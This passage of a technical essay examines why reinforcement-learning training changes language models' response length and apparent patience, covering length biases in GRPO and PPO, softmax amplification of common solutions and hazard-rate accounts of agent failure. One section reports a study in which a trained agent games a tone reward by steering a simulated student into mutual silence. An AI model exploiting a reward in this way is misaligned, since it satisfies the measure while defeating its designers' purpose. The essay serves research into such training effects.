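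Chance may play a part. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) notes that a batch of the model's own responses may contain no examples of a rare behaviour, and the update then does nothing to maintain it. If 2% of responses are long successes, a group of 8 contains none about 85% of the time. In a group of 64, the size Shenfeld and colleagues used, the chance is still 27%.

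### Starting from longer or shorter answers

The most relevant recent evidence on length comes from *DeReason* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares GRPO runs started from two versions of Qwen3-4B-Base. One was the pretrained model, and the other had first been trained to imitate solutions from an instruction-tuned model of the same size. Both runs rewarded correct answers to science and maths questions and capped responses at 8,192 tokens.

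The version trained on imitation started with long responses, and its high-scoring ones shortened from about 4,200 tokens to 3,000 during reinforcement learning. The pretrained version's responses started at about 1,200 tokens. Its high-scoring responses then stayed at that length or grew, while its low-scoring ones shrank to under 500.

Successful answers to the same problem became more than a quarter shorter, which would be hard to explain if the starting model's habits had persisted completely. But the two runs began about 3,000 tokens apart under the same kind of reward, and the longer one remained long. The starting model seems to have had a large influence that training gradually reduced. The two versions also differed in knowledge and in how varied their responses were, so the comparison doesn't show that initial length alone caused the remaining gap.

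A model's usual response length can apparently persist through reinforcement learning on one kind of task and change by a third on another. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), the base model averaged 466 tokens on a set of maths problems, and the models trained by reinforcement learning averaged between 433 and 557. On open-ended requests, the models trained with an answer checker averaged about 440 tokens, down from 668. Those trained with a learned reward model averaged between 400 and 729, depending on the training prompts.

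### Small divergence, large change

Even if training does keep the policy close to the starting model in KL divergence, the policy may behave very differently. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how. A model trained by prediction gives at least some probability to simple patterns of behaviour, even ones it has never seen a person follow. Once such a pattern has begun, the model gives a high probability to its continuing. A policy can therefore start the pattern with a one-time increase in KL divergence and keep it going with almost no further increase.

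Their theorem makes this precise for an ideal predictor that gives some weight to every computable pattern and more weight to those with short programs. After a simple event that has never happened before, some nearly optimal policy has a KL divergence from the predictor that doesn't grow with the time remaining. The divergence depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the goal and the event.

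They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and a trained agent built on the same model played the teacher. The agent received more reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. They did not discount rewards, and they replaced the usual penalty with a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence earned a fairly high reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages, and staying silent after that used little more. With 10 nats it managed this only some of the time. Ten nats is enough to make likely something the starting model would do about once in 22,000 tries, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep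 answering a student with silence.

The same arithmetic applies to length. If a starting model opens one response in a thousand with a plan to check every step three times, a policy that always opens this way diverges from the starting model by about 6.9 nats. Carrying out the plan adds almost nothing, since the starting model also tends to follow a plan once it has written one. The divergence is therefore about the same whether the checks take 500 tokens or 50,000.

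This does not refute *RL's Razor*, because the theorem's tie-breaking applies to responses that earn equal reward, and silence earned more. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to confirm their theory directly. But if slow, repetitive checking raised accuracy slightly, closeness to the starting model would do little to prevent a large change in pace.

### The pace a model inherits

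This view predicts that two developers could train with the same undiscounted reward and get policies with very different paces because they started from different models. A model that restates every question before answering would keep doing so if that neither helped nor hurt. One that learned from terse solutions would stay terse unless longer ones succeeded more often. A model may have inherited some of its pace from a series of earlier models, since developers often use one model's answers to tune another, as Hu and colleagues did.

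The view similarly predicts that if a starting model tends to accept a smaller reward now over a larger one later, maths training at γ = 1 will not make it more patient. Discount rates inferred from models' stated choices may then reflect a tendency that existed before reinforcement learning. Song and Zhu's results loosely fit this view, since training on the safety-test task barely affected the model's choices in the physics task.

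On the evidence so far, the starting model mostly determines which habits are available and strongly influences solution length early in training. Training preserves the exact proportions of those habits much less well than the idealized theory implies, so a model that starts with three short solutions for every long one could plausibly end up writing only one kind.

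## The view that the optimizer decides

Training moves a policy toward its objective through thousands of small changes to the network, which the optimizer computes from rewards. According to the third view, details of this algorithm can make solutions longer or shorter even when the objective ranks long and short solutions equally. That could explain how a model that starts with a mix of short and long solutions might end up writing mostly one kind.

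Some of these details depart from the objective, and developers can remove them. Another comes from how language models compute probabilities, and it remains even when the algorithm follows the objective exactly.

### Dividing by length

The algorithm first gives every response an advantage, a number that is positive if the response did better than expected and negative if it did worse. GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt, calculates the advantage of response *i* from its reward *R*ᵢ as

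$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

It then makes the tokens in a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The original form of GRPO uses length normalization, which means it weights each token by the advantage divided by the number of tokens in the response.

If two correct responses each have an advantage of +1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, each token gets a weight of 0.01 in the short response and 0.001 in the long one. If both are wrong and have an advantage of −1, the weights are −0.01 and −0.001. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this weighting favours short responses among correct answers and long ones among wrong answers. The undiscounted objective has neither bias. Its exact gradient, the direction of change that raises the average reward fastest,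 gives every token the same weight however long the response is.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer response also has more tokens to add up. The totals are indeed equal, since 100 × 0.01 and 1,000 × 0.001 both come to 1. But the length of a response depends heavily on a few tokens, such as the one that ends it. Suppose a model has already made a fatal mistake by token 100, and will be wrong whether it stops there or continues to token 1,000. Stopping gets a weight of −0.01 at that token and continuing gets −0.001, so over many attempts training shifts probability from stopping to continuing. If the answer is already certain to be right, the same arithmetic shifts probability towards stopping. (Fatemi and colleagues reach the same two conclusions by a different argument.)

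Correct responses should therefore get shorter and wrong ones longer, and the effect on the average should depend on how many there are of each. GRPO's formula complicates this slightly. As Fatemi and colleagues show, if *k* of *N* responses are correct, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{N-k}}$$

With six of eight responses correct, each correct response gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The totals are +3.46 and −3.46, so neither group dominates the update. But the correct responses are getting shorter and they are the majority, so the average length should fall. With two of eight correct, most responses are wrong and getting longer, so the average should rise. Responses should therefore shorten at high accuracy and lengthen at low accuracy, with the turning point at 50% if both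 kinds react equally to advantages of equal size. When all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the effect disappears.

Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in a model that reads images as well as text. They sorted geometry problems by how often the model solved them in eight attempts, then used GRPO to train it on one level of difficulty at a time. Training on hard problems, which the model had solved at most 25% of the time, made responses much longer but barely more accurate. Training on easy ones, which it had solved at least 75% of the time, made responses shorter and more accurate. Hard problems may need longer solutions, so difficulty could lengthen responses without any bias in the optimizer, but the small gain in accuracy suggests that much of the added length did not help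 the model solve them.

A result from Fatemi and colleagues fits the prediction less well. They trained a model on three sets of competition problems that it initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. All three rates are below one half, yet in every set responses got shorter as accuracy improved, under both GRPO and an older algorithm, PPO. One likely reason is that this model's wrong answers were already much longer than its correct ones, at about 14,300 tokens against 7,500 on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. Turning wrong answers into correct ones would then reduce the average length even if neither kind changed in length.

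In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at the role of wrong answers. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. When they trained the model only to imitate its own correct responses, response lengths stayed roughly constant. When the training also made the tokens of wrong responses less likely, correct responses grew slightly longer, while wrong ones shrank at first and then grew substantially, much as they did under GRPO.

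### What happens without the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues corrected the bias in a variant they call Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), which divides by a constant instead of the length of each response. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO on competition maths, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and no penalty for departing from the starting model. Responses grew longer under both algorithms while the reward was rising. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this later growth, and the model trained with it gave much shorter wrong answers on a set of five maths benchmarks. Dr. GRPO doesn't appear to harm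 reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, which Liu, Chen and colleagues describe as a record for a model of its kind at the time.

They also found length normalization in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although the published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where dividing by length is harmless because every block of text has the same length. If they are right, reasoning models' responses grew longer partly because of a line of code that nobody chose for that effect.

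The same line of code can also make responses shorter. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), a relative of GRPO that also divides by length. Both algorithms ignore updates that would take the policy too far from the one that wrote the responses. GRPO ignores individual tokens, whereas GSPO ignores whole responses and, under common settings, more wrong ones than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update and push the policy towards brevity. Liu, Yin and colleagues consider the length bias fairly minor in GRPO, where correct and wrong responses roughly balance.

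When Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct was trained with each algorithm and everything else was kept the same, its responses grew under GRPO and steadily shrank under GSPO. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was almost identical, at 44.0% and 43.6%. These results are strong evidence for the optimizer view, but the training problems also mattered, since responses grew under GSPO as well when a set of harder maths problems was added.

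Their own method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length, which cancels the division. They compared it with GSPO on two text models:

| Model | Average length, GSPO | Average length, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens | 76.7% | 83.6% |

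Removing the division thus restrained response length in one experiment and increased it by half or more in another. The reward in the second experiment did depend on length, because it included a small penalty for responses near the maximum. But the penalty began only at about 28,700 tokens, far above either average length.

### How PPO spreads credit

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. PPO (proximal policy optimization), on which GRPO is based, can give each token its own. It uses a second network, the value model, which reads a partial response and estimates the reward that the finished one will earn. When the estimate changes from one token to the next, or when the final reward differs from the last estimate, the difference is a kind of surprise, δ. The advantage of a token adds up the surprises from that token onwards, with each one shrunk by a factor λ for every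 step of distance:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

A common setting is λ = 0.95 with γ = 1. A surprise at the end of the response is then scaled to about 0.6% of its size when it is credited to a token 100 steps earlier. λ reduces only the credit that earlier tokens get for a surprise, unlike a discount (γ < 1), which reduces the value of the reward itself. If the value model were perfect, the average update would be the same at every λ. In practice the value model makes errors, so λ affects what the policy learns.

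Fatemi and colleagues work out what this means for length. Suppose a response has *T* tokens and ends with a surprise *R*, the final reward minus the last estimate. Across all the tokens, the credit for this surprise adds up to *R*(1 + λ + λ² + …), which for a long response is about *R*/(1 − λ), or 20*R* at λ = 0.95. The program then averages over the *T* tokens, so the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is roughly

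$$L\approx-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

plus an error term that stays bounded as responses get longer. If *R* is 1, the loss is about −0.2 for a response of 100 tokens and −0.02 for one of 1,000, so the short response has the lower loss. If *R* is −1, the losses are about 0.2 and 0.02, and the long response has the lower one. They conclude that with λ below 1, PPO favours short responses when the reward is positive and long ones when it is negative.

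At λ = 1, every token gets full credit for the final surprise, so the average is *R* and the main term no longer depends on length. But the value model's errors add up along the response, so the error term grows in proportion to *T*. Fatemi and colleagues argue that this makes training slower and less stable, and may favour short responses whether right or wrong. They recommend keeping λ below 1.

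The result for λ below 1 depends on averaging over *T*. Without that step, the total for any long response would be about *R*/(1 − λ), and the preference would disappear from the main term. PPO's bias therefore again comes partly from length normalization. A low loss for long responses doesn't in itself make responses longer, because an update can change only the probabilities of tokens, not the length of text already written. A more direct explanation for long wrong answers is that at λ = 0.95, about 95% of the penalty for the final surprise falls on the last 60 tokens. These include the token that ends the response, so training mainly discourages the model from stopping where it did.

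Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every attempt earned a reward of −0.5, so length didn't affect the reward. The responses still got longer, and the loss fell as they did. The falling loss doesn't show what caused the growth, because the formula makes the loss fall with length in any case. When they trained the same model with GRPO on four such problems, it quickly converged on outputs of fewer than 80 tokens. All the advantages were zero, so only the penalty for departing from the starting model affected training, and they think this penalty was lower for short responses.

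The two algorithms thus changed the same model's response length in opposite directions on problems where length had no effect on the reward. Under PPO, the model spent more and more tokens on problems it had never solved, although it had not learned from the reward that further effort would help. An observer who saw only that run might have thought the model was becoming more persistent.

Fatemi and colleagues also used PPO to shorten responses, by training two reasoning models on eight maths problems that the models could sometimes solve. Average response length across four benchmarks fell by 54% for the smaller model, from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, and by 40% for the larger one, from 5,249 to 3,149. The training used no discount and no explicit penalty on length. However, a response received −1 if it had no final answer in the required format, and −0.5 if it had a wrong answer in that format.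 A response that ran into the length limit would usually have no final answer, so the reward may have contributed to the shortening.

They describe accuracy as stable or improved, but the slight rise in the averages came only from large gains on a multiple-choice science benchmark. On the three maths benchmarks, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points for both models, so the shorter maths solutions were slightly worse by the standard of the undiscounted objective.

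### Why common solutions crowd out rare ones

Even an optimizer that follows the undiscounted objective exactly doesn't preserve the mix of successful solutions. A language model computes a score (the logit) for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If θᵢ is the logit of option *i*, its probability is

$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

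To see the effect on length, treat the model's whole response as a single choice with three options: a short success, a long success and a failure. Fatemi and colleagues derive the gradient of the softmax in an appendix. Reinforcing one option raises its own logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that option's probability. Averaged over the options that the policy samples, and weighted by reward, each logit moves at the rate

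$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\pi_i\,(r_i-J)$$

where *r*ᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *J* is the current success rate.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the model starts with 6% short successes, 2% long successes and 92% failures. Both kinds of success have the same reward, so *r* − *J* is 0.92 for each. The short solution's logit rises at 0.06 × 0.92, or about 0.055, and the long one's at 0.02 × 0.92, or about 0.018. Training reinforces the short solution three times as often because the policy samples it three times as often. The gap between the two logits therefore widens, which increases the ratio of the short solution's probability to the long one's.

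A short calculation shows how far it widens. Since πᵢ is e^θᵢ divided by a sum *Z* that is the same for every option, the equation for either success can be rearranged as

$$e^{-\theta_i}\,\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\frac{1-J}{Z}$$

The right-hand side is the same for both successes, and the left-hand side is the rate of change of −exp(−θᵢ). The difference exp(−θ₁) − exp(−θ₂) therefore stays constant throughout training. The sum of all three logits also stays constant, because their rates of change add up to zero. If each logit starts as the logarithm of its option's probability, the constant difference is 1/0.06 − 1/0.02, or about −33.3. These two conditions determine the mix at any success rate:

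| Success rate | Short successes | Long successes | Ratio of short to long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (start) | 6.0% | 2.0% | 3:1 |
| 50% | 44.1% | 5.9% | 7.5:1 |
| 95% | 91.8% | 3.2% | 29:1 |
| 99% | 97.5% | 1.5% | 65:1 |

Idealized conditioning on success would keep the ratio at 3:1 and end with 75% short solutions and 25% long ones. Fitting the model to that mix in small steps would at first raise the short solution's logit three times as fast as the long one's, as ordinary training does. But if the target stayed fixed, further steps would reduce the share of short solutions whenever it exceeded 75%. In ordinary training, the policy changes slightly and then generates the next batch of responses itself. If the ratio has drifted to 3.1:1, the new successes also arrive at about 3.1:1, so training doesn't restore the original mix.

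The 29:1 ratio assumes that all failures are a single option. If they are spread over a very large number of wrong answers, training barely lowers the logit of any one of them, so the logits of the successes have to rise further to reach the same success rate. The ratio at a 95% success rate is then about 580:1. A real network also chooses one token at a time and shares its parameters across problems, so neither ratio is a forecast, and the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

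The optimizer amplifies whatever difference the starting model had, so it doesn't favour short solutions as such. If the model started with 2% short successes and 6% long ones, the long ones would lead by 29 to 1 at the same point. This amplification may help explain why the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained settled on one kind of quotation mark when both kinds worked, but it doesn't explain the cases where an initially less common style won.

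Dr. GRPO doesn't remove this effect, because the effect is a property of the objective's gradient, which Dr. GRPO follows. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't remove it either. That division multiplies all the rates for a given problem by the same number, so it changes only the speed. Length normalization would increase a short solution's lead and reduce a long one's.

### Whether longer responses mean better reasoning

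The main objection to the optimizer view is that responses grow because longer reasoning is better. DeepSeek's report on its R1 models, which popularized this kind of training, connected the growth with skills such as backtracking and checking their own work. Liu, Yin and colleagues likewise treat faster growth under LUSPO as a sign of greater capability. If this is right, the extra tokens delay the answer but improve it, and the undiscounted objective is enough to explain them.

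Their accuracy results support the objection, since the models that wrote more also solved more problems. So do the Countdown results, in which the version that also trained on wrong answers reached 65.9% accuracy, versus 53.6% for the version that imitated only correct ones. But a change in the algorithm can improve accuracy and increase length separately. In the LUSPO experiments, for example, correcting the weights may have helped the model learn from long solutions even if not every extra token was useful.

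Other evidence suggests that the length of a response is often a poor guide to the quality of its reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind R1-Zero, already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used this kind of self-reflection more often, but the responses that contained it were not necessarily more accurate. Xiao and colleagues rewarded their vision-language model for longer correct answers, and separately for shorter ones. Length changed a great deal in both cases, but accuracy changed only a little.

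Dr. GRPO provides the clearest evidence of how much response length grows without the length bias. Responses still became longer while the reward was rising, as they would if the delay were useful. The optimizer seems to have caused the growth that continued after the reward slowed, and much of the extra length in wrong answers.

However, length normalization may not fully explain how training on wrong responses affects response length. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a reasoning model only on its correct responses and another only on its wrong ones. When they capped responses at 8,192 tokens, the copy trained on wrong responses lost 5.3 points of accuracy on the AIME and the other lost 3.8, which suggests that the first relied more on long responses. With the length bias removed from training, the losses were 4.9 and 3.7 points, so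 most of the difference remained. Lost accuracy is only an indirect measure of length, and the differences are small.

When the number of steps grows along with the reward, some of the added steps can still be unnecessary, since a model that learns to check its work on hard problems may start to check easy ones too.

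## The view that training still favours haste

A longer solution also gives a model more chances to go wrong. On the fourth view, long trajectories succeed less often than short ones, so training at γ = 1 pushes a policy towards haste much as a discount would. This pressure would remain even if developers removed every length bias from the optimizer.

### Risk that works like a discount

Suppose every step carries the same small chance *h* of a fatal error, meaning one that the model never repairs. The model then completes an *L*-step solution with probability

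$$P(\text{success})=(1-h)^L$$

This has the same form as a discount factor of 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.1%, a 100-step solution succeeds about 90% of the time and a 1,000-step solution about 37%, which matches the earlier figures for γ = 0.999. This risk comes from the model's own mistakes rather than the random interruptions that Dewanto and Gallagher discuss, so training can reduce it.

This kind of risk means that idle delay lowers the expected reward even without discounting. If a policy adds 100 useless steps to a solution that would have worked 80% of the time, its success rate drops to about 72%. Fewer of the padded attempts are correct, so training reinforces the padding less often.

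A policy that hurries for this reason isn't necessarily impatient. It may give late successes full weight but have fewer of them. A policy that has learned to avoid the risk should still wait for a larger reward when waiting is safe, while one that has only learned to be brief might not. The two could look the same on the training tasks.

The link between risk and discounting goes back to a 1998 paper by P. D. Sozou, *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*. (The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far.) Nafi, Ali and Hsu (2022), in *Hyperbolically Discounted Advantage Estimation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, summarize the result. A known, constant hazard rate gives ordinary exponential discounting. If the rate is uncertain and follows an exponential distribution with mean *k*, the chance of surviving *t* steps is 1/(1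 + *kt*), which gives hyperbolic discounting, the pattern that researchers have found in humans and animals. With an average rate of 0.1%, the two cases compare as follows:

| Steps | Survival, rate known to be 0.1% | Survival, rate uncertain but 0.1% on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 9.1% |

The columns diverge because a long run without failure suggests that the task is one of the safer ones. A model trained on a mix of safe and risky tasks might therefore face an implied discount that is steep at first and much gentler later.

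### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. It estimated the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time. Task length here means how long the task takes a person, regardless of how many steps the agent needs.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those human minutes. Each agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square its chance of success. The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to succeed 80% of the time:

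$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}}=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.32$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, had a 50% length of 59 minutes. From this, the constant-risk model predicts an 80% length of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the whole, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Humans did better on long tasks than that model predicts. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

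The prediction fits later agents less well. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) refitted METR's data, and the slopes of the fitted curves imply a ratio of about 0.29 for GPT-5 and less than 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.5. Both are below 0.32, so these agents are less reliable on short tasks than their 50% lengths would suggest.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-risk model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis that fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to the same kind of data. The Weibull's shape parameter is 1 if the hazard rate is constant and below 1 if it falls over time. The estimates were below 1 for every agent and mostly around 0.6, which would make the 80% length only about 15% of the 50% length. Claude Opus 4.5 still puzzled Ord because its 50% length was very long but its 80% length was only average. An unusually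 low shape parameter would explain this, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents.

A falling hazard rate would weaken the case for haste on long tasks, since each further step would carry less risk than the one before. But Zhao argues that METR's success curves can't establish that the rate falls. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the longest successes come disproportionately from the safer tasks. The average hazard can therefore fall even if the hazard within each task is constant, as in Sozou's calculation. Many of these curves are compatible even with a hazard that rises within each task.

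Repeated runs also help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, two attempts at a task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a similar task twice as long, so the chance that both attempts succeed should equal the success rate at double the length. If the risk falls during a task, the length with the matching success rate is more than double, and if it rises, less than double.

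In the main analyses, Zhao found no agent for which the matching length was clearly more than double. For the five strongest agents in METR's original data it was clearly less, which suggests a rising hazard. In the newer data, that result disappeared when the analysis included only tasks whose lengths were based on timed human attempts. The method also assumes, among other things, that repeated runs are independent, and a rising hazard might only mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human working time. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, which Zhao then checked. Its results weaken the claim of a falling hazard more than they support any particular alternative.

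*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* interprets a task's length as a measure of difficulty, like an opponent's strength rating in a game, rather than a count of risky steps. In the simplest version, an agent of strength *a* completes a task of length *t* with probability *a*/(*a* + *t*), so the 80% length is a quarter of the 50% length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that gives an 80% length of just under 15 minutes, slightly closer to METR's estimate than the figure from Ord's model. If this reading is right, the curve implies no discount per step.

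METR's figures are weak evidence for the haste view because they compare different tasks, whereas the view is about longer and shorter ways of doing the same task. They also don't show how many model steps correspond to a human minute.

### Learning from rare successes

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison. It holds the difficulty of each decision fixed by using tasks with identical rules and reasoning that differ only in how many actions success requires. Longer action sequences alone made training severely unstable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding successes and of working out which actions deserve credit for them.

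The first problem follows from the formula for risk. GRPO learns from a group of attempts only if some succeed and others fail. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which describes outcome-only training for agents on long tasks, gives the probability of such a mixed group as

$$P_{\text{mixed}}=1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

for *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of a fatal error on every turn. It succeeds about 60% of the time on a 10-turn task and 4.6% of the time on a 60-turn task. A group of eight attempts is mixed 98% of the time for the short task but only 31% of the time for the long one. With 32 attempts, the figure for the long task rises to 78%.

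If a task has both a 10-turn and a 60-turn solution, and the agent tries them equally often at first, about 13 of every 14 early successes will come from the short one. Training would reinforce the short solution sooner and more often, and the amplification that the optimizer view describes could make that lead permanent. The agent might then never practise the long solution enough, even if it would have worked better after some practice.

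The second problem is that a final reward gives little information about any particular action in a long run. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. With GRPO, the model completed 76.7% of tasks that needed at most four actions and 53.5% of those that needed more than seven. Fewer than 27% of training runs succeeded fully. At the peak, over 40% of the actions that the model repeated in identical situations got positive credit in some runs and negative credit in others, because later actions had decided the outcome.

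*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that the variance in an action's final return can grow exponentially with the length of the run. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) cautions that no universal rule links the noise in training updates to length alone, because the noise also depends on the policy and on how the algorithm calculates credit. Noise can favour short solutions only indirectly, by slowing the learning of long ones. This matters if the policy has settled on a short solution by the time the signal becomes clear.

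Wang and colleagues tried a remedy that reintroduces discounting. They split each run at milestones, such as picking up the right object, and rewarded the actions before each milestone with a decay factor of 0.95 per step. Success on the long tasks rose to 92.9%. The method was meant partly to encourage efficiency, so it gave the agent an explicit incentive to reach each milestone quickly.

Other remedies suggest that early haste need not last. Kim and colleagues found that models trained on shortened tasks did better on the longer versions than models trained on the longer versions from the start. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a research agent whose developers started with a small allowance of tool calls and gradually raised it to 75 turns, because extra turns early in training mostly prolonged runs that were already failing.

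### An agent whose runs got shorter

*Explore More, Drift Less* comes closest to showing what happens to run length under a pure outcome reward. It describes training Qwen3-14B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. A run earned 1 if it passed every test at the end and 0 otherwise, with a limit of 50 turns. Runs averaged 42.5 turns over the whole of training. The paper gives no turn counts for separate stages, but it mentions that generating runs took less time as they became shorter.

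Length normalization can't explain the shortening, because the training loss weighted all the agent's tokens equally. The haste view predicts shorter runs, but there are other possible causes. Failed runs may have continued until they reached the turn limit. The average would then have fallen as failures became rarer, even if successful runs stayed the same length, and by the end over 99% of training runs succeeded. The turn limit also acted as a deadline, since unfinished runs received no reward. The drop may also have been modest. If the average had started at the 50-turn limit and fallen steadily, it would have ended at 35.

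The trained agent could still make good use of extra time. When its developers doubled the turn limit, allowed longer contexts and changed the sampling settings somewhat, its success rate on the standard test set rose from 79.5% to 83.2%, mostly because of gains on the hardest tasks. An agent that had only learned to finish early would have gained little.

Some developers reward longer searches directly. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes a search agent that earns a limited bonus for tool calls, but only if its answer has earned some reward. The stated reason is that, among successful runs, a reward for the answer alone gives little incentive to keep exploring. The problem described is indifference to length, which the undiscounted objective would produce even without any extra pressure towards haste.

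### Steps that lower the risk

The main objection to the haste view is that the formula counts every step as a risk, although some steps reduce risk. Suppose a task takes 100 working steps, each with a 1% chance of a fatal error. The agent succeeds about 37% of the time. If it adds a check after each working step that catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the run is twice as long, but the risk falls to 0.1% per working step and the agent succeeds about 90% of the time. Even if each check carried a 0.1% risk of its own, the agent would still succeed about 82% of the time. Undiscounted training would therefore favour the slower agent by a wide margin.

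The checks are useful delay, so the haste view holds only if most steps in long trajectories add more risk than they remove. Whether they do seems to depend on the task. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that training with a 50-turn limit helped on AppWorld, where a task can involve several apps, but hurt on BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly.

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that training an agent on longer runs made it more persistent, which helped on tasks that required recovery from errors but could hurt on easy ones. On an easy text-editing task, the more persistent version succeeded in three of eight attempts and took 23.1 rounds on average, while a version trained on shorter runs succeeded in five and took 13.0. Eight attempts are too few to establish the difference, but failures on another easy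 task show how persistence can do harm. The agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and then broke the script or kept making the same correction.

### What happens as models make fewer mistakes

If the risk per step falls, the implied discount fades with it:

| Fatal errors per step | Implied discount factor | Steps that halve the chance of success | Success lost to 100 idle steps |
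|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 69 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 693 | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1.0% |

In Ord's original model, halving the risk doubles the length of task an agent can complete at any given success rate. A sufficiently reliable agent would lose almost nothing by taking a few hundred unnecessary steps, so this source of haste would nearly disappear on tasks of today's length.

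Developers, however, tend to give better models longer tasks. If a model succeeds half the time, adding idle steps that make the run 10% longer lowers its success rate to about 47%, whatever the risk per step. As long as training tasks are hard enough that the model succeeds about half the time, the pressure against adding 10% more steps stays the same, even though the implied discount per step shrinks as models improve.

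The pressure largely disappears on tasks that the model almost always solves. Late in the AppWorld training, most groups contained only successes, and such groups produce no learning signal from the reward. Any padding left by then could remain, because it no longer caused enough failures for training to remove it.

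## The view that language models have no single time preference

The sceptical view is that a policy may not have the attitude to delay whose origin the previous four views try to explain. A language model might accept a long wait in one question and refuse it in another because the order of the options changed, or because it reasoned aloud before answering. The model would then have no single time preference for training to shift towards or away from patience.

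Most of the evidence comes from questions about money that researchers have borrowed from economics and psychology. The questions are easy to ask and the answers yield an effective discount rate, but that rate is harder to interpret than it looks.

### Finding the point of indifference

The usual method is to offer a smaller amount now against a larger amount later, and to vary the later amount until the respondent's choice changes. Suppose someone prefers $100 now to $104 in a year, prefers $106 in a year to $100 now, and finds $105 in a year about as good as $100 now. With continuous compounding, the implied rate is

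$$r=\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{X}{100}=\ln 1.05\approx 0.049$$

or 4.9% a year. Here *X* is the later amount that is as good as $100 now, and *T* is the delay in years.

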